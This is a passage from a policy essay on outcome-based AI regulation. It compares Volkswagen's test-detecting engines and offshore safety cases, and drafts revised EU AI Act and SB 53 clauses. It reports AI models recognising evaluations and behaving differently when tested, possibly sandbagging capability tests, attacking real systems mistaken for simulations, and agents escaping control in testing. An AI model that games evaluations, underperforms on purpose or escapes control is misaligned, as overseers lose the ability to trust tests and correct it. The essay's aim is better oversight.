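American limits on diesel exhaust avoided New Zealand's problem, because a laboratory can measure nitrogen oxides precisely. Volkswagen evaded the limits for nearly seven years by programming its engines to recognise the official test. The engines ran cleanly during the test, but on the road they switched to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy and emitted nitrogen oxides at more than 40 times the permitted level, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. One judgment against the company came to $14.7 billion.

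Regulators had met the same problem in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines tuned them to meet emissions limits at the speeds and loads used in the test. On long motorway journeys, the same trucks put out more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers agreed in 1998 to pay $83 million.

The law already banned "defeat devices" when Volkswagen used them, as Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, so a clearer prohibition would not have stopped the company. The deception came to light because researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Since 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory.

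### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real work without anyone intending it, because tests often have features that real tasks lack. A regulator might send the recruitment agent 300 invented CVs with phone numbers that do not exist and former employers that have no websites. If the agent treats career gaps fairly only when the CVs look invented, it will pass the test but still treat real applicants unfairly.

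For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed the hacking exercise from the summer. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test, so the improvement may be partly due to their recognizing the test. OpenAI likewise found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

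A regulator who sees a model behave well in a test cannot assume it will behave the same way in use, although recognising a test does not always change what a model does. When the institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Models can also misjudge whether they are in a test, as Mythos 5 did when it treated a real company's systems as a simulation.

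Regulators therefore need to measure results in use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. An inspector could test the recruitment agent by submitting two realistic applications to a live vacancy, identical except that one includes a year without work, and repeating this across many employers. An inspector could also check the agent's logs of real decisions and have experienced recruiters reread a random sample of the rejected CVs. The paired applications best isolate the effect of the gap, but they waste employers' time and sometimes take a real applicant's place on a shortlist.

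### Safety cases on offshore platforms

In July 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 of the 229 people on board. According to Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, the detailed rules then in force had encouraged operators to tick off requirements instead of studying the hazards on their own platforms. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case for each installation, and the government adopted the idea in 1992.

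An offshore safety case must show that the operator has identified how a major accident could happen and has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. For a gas leak near a compressor, the operator has to explain how workers would detect it, which valves would cut off the gas, how often staff test those valves and what happens if one sticks. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, assesses the document and decides whether to accept it. Operating without an accepted safety case is a criminal offence, according to the UK government's notes on the 2005 version of the rules. This is a plan rule in the National Academies' scheme because the operator has to make and follow the argument, not meet a fixed accident rate.

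Acheampong and colleagues studied oil and gas leaks, which can cause explosions, from 1995 to 2011. After adjusting for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, they found that leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year, or about 40 percent over the whole period. But the data begin three years after the rules did, so they can't be used to compare the rules with the old system. The year-by-year estimates barely change until 2004 and then fall, apart from an erratic figure for 2011. The downward trend is also no longer statistically significant when the model includes the price of oil.

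In the UK government's review of the 2015 rules, most of the companies, worker safety representatives and regulators who responded thought that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. But two consultants, Thompson and Taylor (2018), asked how to make the documents more relevant in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* The evidence is consistent with a real improvement but doesn't prove that safety cases caused it. Still, few rules of any type have better support. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* finds that systematic research on which rules work, and where, is lacking.

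### Four clauses, old and new

The National Academies also found that safety regulators usually combine several kinds of rule. The drafts below do the same. They add a required result to the existing wording where that result can be measured, and otherwise keep a required method or plan.

| Clause | Original wording | Proposed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button (EU AI Act, Article 14) | The overseer must be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | After a stop order, the system shall take no further action and shall withdraw its open requests to other systems. It shall hold any action that nobody can fully undo until the overseer has had time to stop it. |
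| Substantial modification (EU AI Act, Article 3) | A change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or the intended purpose | The provider shall reassess the system before adding an untested tool or model, and whenever its results in use leave the limits in the last assessment, whatever the cause. |
| Deployer (EU AI Act, Article 3) | A body "using an AI system under its authority" | Keep the definition and add: An organisation whose system starts a task shall answer for what other organisations' systems do to complete it. On request, it shall give anyone harmed the reason and the name of the organisation that made the decision. |
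| Compute threshold (California SB 53) | A foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations | Keep the threshold and add: or one that reaches the capability level that the Department of Technology sets each year, with the tools and computing budget that users can obtain. |

Coglianese points out that result rules also vary in who has to prove compliance. In these drafts the company always does.

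| Clause | Who must prove it | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Software firm | Number of actions that take effect after a surprise stop order, with a target of zero | Before sale, then every three months at a sample of customers |
| Substantial modification | Software firm, using customers' records | Error rates and selection rates for different groups, compared with the assessed version | Before any new tool or model, and monthly in use |
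| Deployer | Employer | Whether the reason given matches the log of the company that made the decision | Within 15 days of a complaint |
| Compute threshold | AI laboratory | Longest hacking task that the model completes 80 percent of the time, with 50 million tokens | Before use outside a sealed test, then every six months |

### Stopping the recruitment agent

Suppose the agent reads European dates in the American order, so that 03/11 becomes March instead of November and some applicants appear to have long career gaps. Under the original clause, the agent has already sent its 295 rejections an hour before the HR officer notices the error. The officer presses the button, and it works, but the letters have already gone out. Under the new wording, the agent is still holding the letters when the officer notices, because nobody can fully undo a rejection once an applicant has acted on it. The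 officer cancels all 295, and the agent withdraws its request to the recruitment agency's agent. The invitations can go out at once, since the employer can still cancel an interview.

Applicants would receive rejections a day later, which is a minor drawback. Holding every payment for a day would make a shopping agent useless, so the regulator would have to set different waiting times for different kinds of action. Software firms would also be tempted to label actions as reversible to avoid the hold. The draft uses the words "fully undo" because a firm might otherwise argue that a rejection is reversible, since the employer can always apologise. The hold also does not ensure that anyone reads the letters, so an employer can still comply with Article 14 in form only.

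### Reassessing an agent that drifts

Under the original definition, lawyers must decide whether the notes on past hires that build up in the agent's memory count as a change. The new wording makes that question unnecessary, because the software firm must reassess the agent if the notes push applicants with career gaps far enough down the ranking.

Collecting enough results is difficult. Suppose the agent's first sift passes 10 percent of applicants without career gaps and 7 percent of those with them, and one applicant in five has a gap. The firm would need records of about 3,800 applicants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms. That is about 13 vacancies of 300 applicants each, or 13 years of records for an employer that hires one manager a year. Pooling customers' records could hide the drift. Wiping the agent's memory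 after every vacancy would make customers' results comparable but remove a feature that some of them paid for.

False alarms would be common too. If a firm tracks a single figure with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one in a year. The firm would also have to collect sensitive information about career gaps. A firm that chose its own limits would choose wide ones, so the authority should set a maximum. Assessing new tools and models beforehand is still necessary because results are available only after the agent has started to affect people.

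### Answering for a chain of agents

Suppose the applicant whom the job board removed for a year of sick leave complains to the employer. Today the employer can truthfully reply that its agent never saw the application. Under the added sentence, it has 15 days to find out what happened. It asks the agency, which asks the job board and reports back that the board's filter excludes applicants with gaps of more than six months. The applicant then knows which company to pursue and on what ground. If the employer cannot get an answer, it is liable as if it had made the decision.

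A small warehouse company would need a contract that obliges the agency to answer such questions, and the agency would need one with every job board it uses. Some employers would stop using agents for hiring. Others would move to one large platform that runs the whole chain itself, which would make complaints easier to trace but reduce competition. The clause also helps only people who complain, and the other 399 people whom the filter removed would probably never hear of the vacancy.

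### Covering a model below 10^26 operations

SB 53 does not treat a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model, even if it can complete a 14-hour hacking task using up to 50 million tokens. If the department set the level for 2027 at eight hours, the model would be covered, and its developer would take on a frontier developer's duties even if it had never trained a larger model.

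A capability level gives no warning before training ends, so the compute threshold should stay for large runs. A model might also do worse on tasks that it recognises as a test, with or without the developer's help, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. A developer could also try less hard to get a good score. To catch this, the department could compare the declared level with records of real use. If customers' agents regularly finish 12-hour hacking tasks on the customers' own systems, a declared level of five hours is too low. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, recommends considering large penalties where evasion is likely or costly. The penalty here would have to exceed what a developer saves by staying outside the law.

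### Vagueness and the cost to small firms

Companies complain that they can't tell in advance whether they comply with a rule such as "had time to stop it". Some of that vagueness is deliberate, because a precise rule would force officials to state how much harm they accept. May reports that only 20 percent of surveyed American officials who help write building codes felt comfortable specifying an acceptable number of deaths from fire.

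Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by publishing an approved method alongside the required result. For example, a software firm that holds every rejection for 24 hours and shows the overseer a random sample of 20 would count as complying. A firm could use a better method if it proved that the method works. The American fire safety code offers builders a similar choice. New Zealand also had approved methods, but none for keeping rain out, where builders most needed one.

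An approved method also helps small firms, which may lack the staff for elaborate tests or plans. A threshold test of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, at 50 million tokens an attempt and $5 per million tokens, would cost $250,000. A large laboratory could easily afford that, but it might ruin a team of ten. The state could pay for and run the test for small developers, and would then not have to rely on their own results. Lawmakers could also let small employers pass the job of answering complaints to an insured agency. Some small suppliers would still leave the market, and lawmakers should count that as a disadvantage of the drafts.

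### Harm that comes before the measurement

When a rule relies on results measured in use, people may be harmed before anyone measures the result. This is tolerable for unfair rejections, because the harm to each person is limited and regulators can correct the agent before it harms thousands more. It is unacceptable for a hacking agent that could shut down a hospital. The stop clause therefore keeps a fixed method, the waiting period, for irreversible actions.

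Catastrophes, like deaths in a small fleet of robotaxis, happen too rarely to measure. The National Academies suggest that regulators and industry track near misses instead, although near misses may not predict major accidents well enough to serve as legal limits. OpenAI's agents escaped its control more than 80 times in testing, and a regulator who received reports of those escapes would have had good reason to inspect the laboratory. For risks of this kind, a safety case fits better than a result rule. The developer would have to explain why its agents could not reach outside systems, with evidence such as a recent attempt by its own staff to break out, and the regulator could reject an unconvincing argument before the test began.

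### Regulators without enough staff

Outcome-based rules depend on people who can read a safety case or rerun a test. American meat inspectors had trouble with a similar change in 1997. Until then they had inspected carcasses by sight and smell. The new system required processors to write plans for controlling contamination, and many inspectors lacked the training in microbiology to judge them. The government also tested meat for *Salmonella* to check the plans. Even so, inspectors took no action over repeated problems at a ConAgra beef plant from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an outbreak of *E. coli*.

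The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its target of 140, but they also promote research and industry. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, an independent evaluator, employs about 30 people to study essentially one kind of risk. Pay is part of the AI Office's staffing problem.

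| Employer | Annual pay for senior technical staff |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000 |

Making companies prove compliance saves regulators some work, because regulators check the evidence instead of producing it. Outside evaluators could do more of the checking. But New Zealand let building developers pick their own certifiers, and certifiers who depend on developers for work have little reason to refuse approval. The regulator should therefore assign the evaluator and bill the company.

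Enforcing the four drafts takes very different amounts of expertise. An inspector can test the stop clause by ordering a stop and counting the actions that follow, and can check an employer's answer to a complaint against a log entry. Checking drift takes a statistician and several months of records, and the capability test takes specialists whom the AI companies are also trying to hire. A regulator with a small staff should therefore start with the stop clause and the duty to answer complaints.

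### Keeping rules current

Reviews work only if someone has collected the evidence. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) drew on five studies to evaluate the new safety case system within three years. New Zealand's building regime ran for almost a decade before the crisis forced an inquiry. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation* cites weak feedback from local councils and confusion over who should identify and analyse failures as causes. Mumford, who studied the same case, suggests treating new regulatory regimes as experiments and asks whether this would have given early warning.

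A useful review clause for AI would therefore specify the data needed for the review as well as its date. For the drafts above, it could require the authority to publish each year how many surprise stops failed, how often drift led to a new assessment, and how many complaints went unanswered after 15 days. Surveys of regulated companies, which formed a large part of the British offshore review, are a weaker check because companies may like a rule for reasons that have little to do with safety.

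Delegated powers let officials change a detail without a new statute. The European Commission can already change the 10^25 threshold this way. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives it these powers for five years, renewed automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so it would need a new grant of power to update the capability level in the proposed clause. The legislature could limit the grant to the number, the list of tests and the token budget, and keep decisions about duties and fines for itself. Companies would then lobby the department instead of the legislature, and the department would be easier to hold to account if it had to publish its reasons.

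An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This removes outdated rules, but it also lets opponents end a rule by doing nothing. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If a compute threshold expired in the same way, no threshold would replace it.

Lawmakers can reverse the default by making the threshold change automatically. California's law could divide its threshold by six each year, in line with the estimated gain in training efficiency, unless the department publishes reasons for a different figure. Within two years the threshold would probably cover many harmless models, giving their developers a strong reason to bring the department evidence instead of delaying the review.

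Approved methods are the best candidates for ordinary expiry, because the duty behind them continues after the approval ends. For example, approval for the 24-hour hold could lapse after two years unless the regulator confirms, from that period's stop tests, that the hold still works. If the regulator did nothing, software firms would lose the easy way to comply and would have to prove that they achieve the required result.
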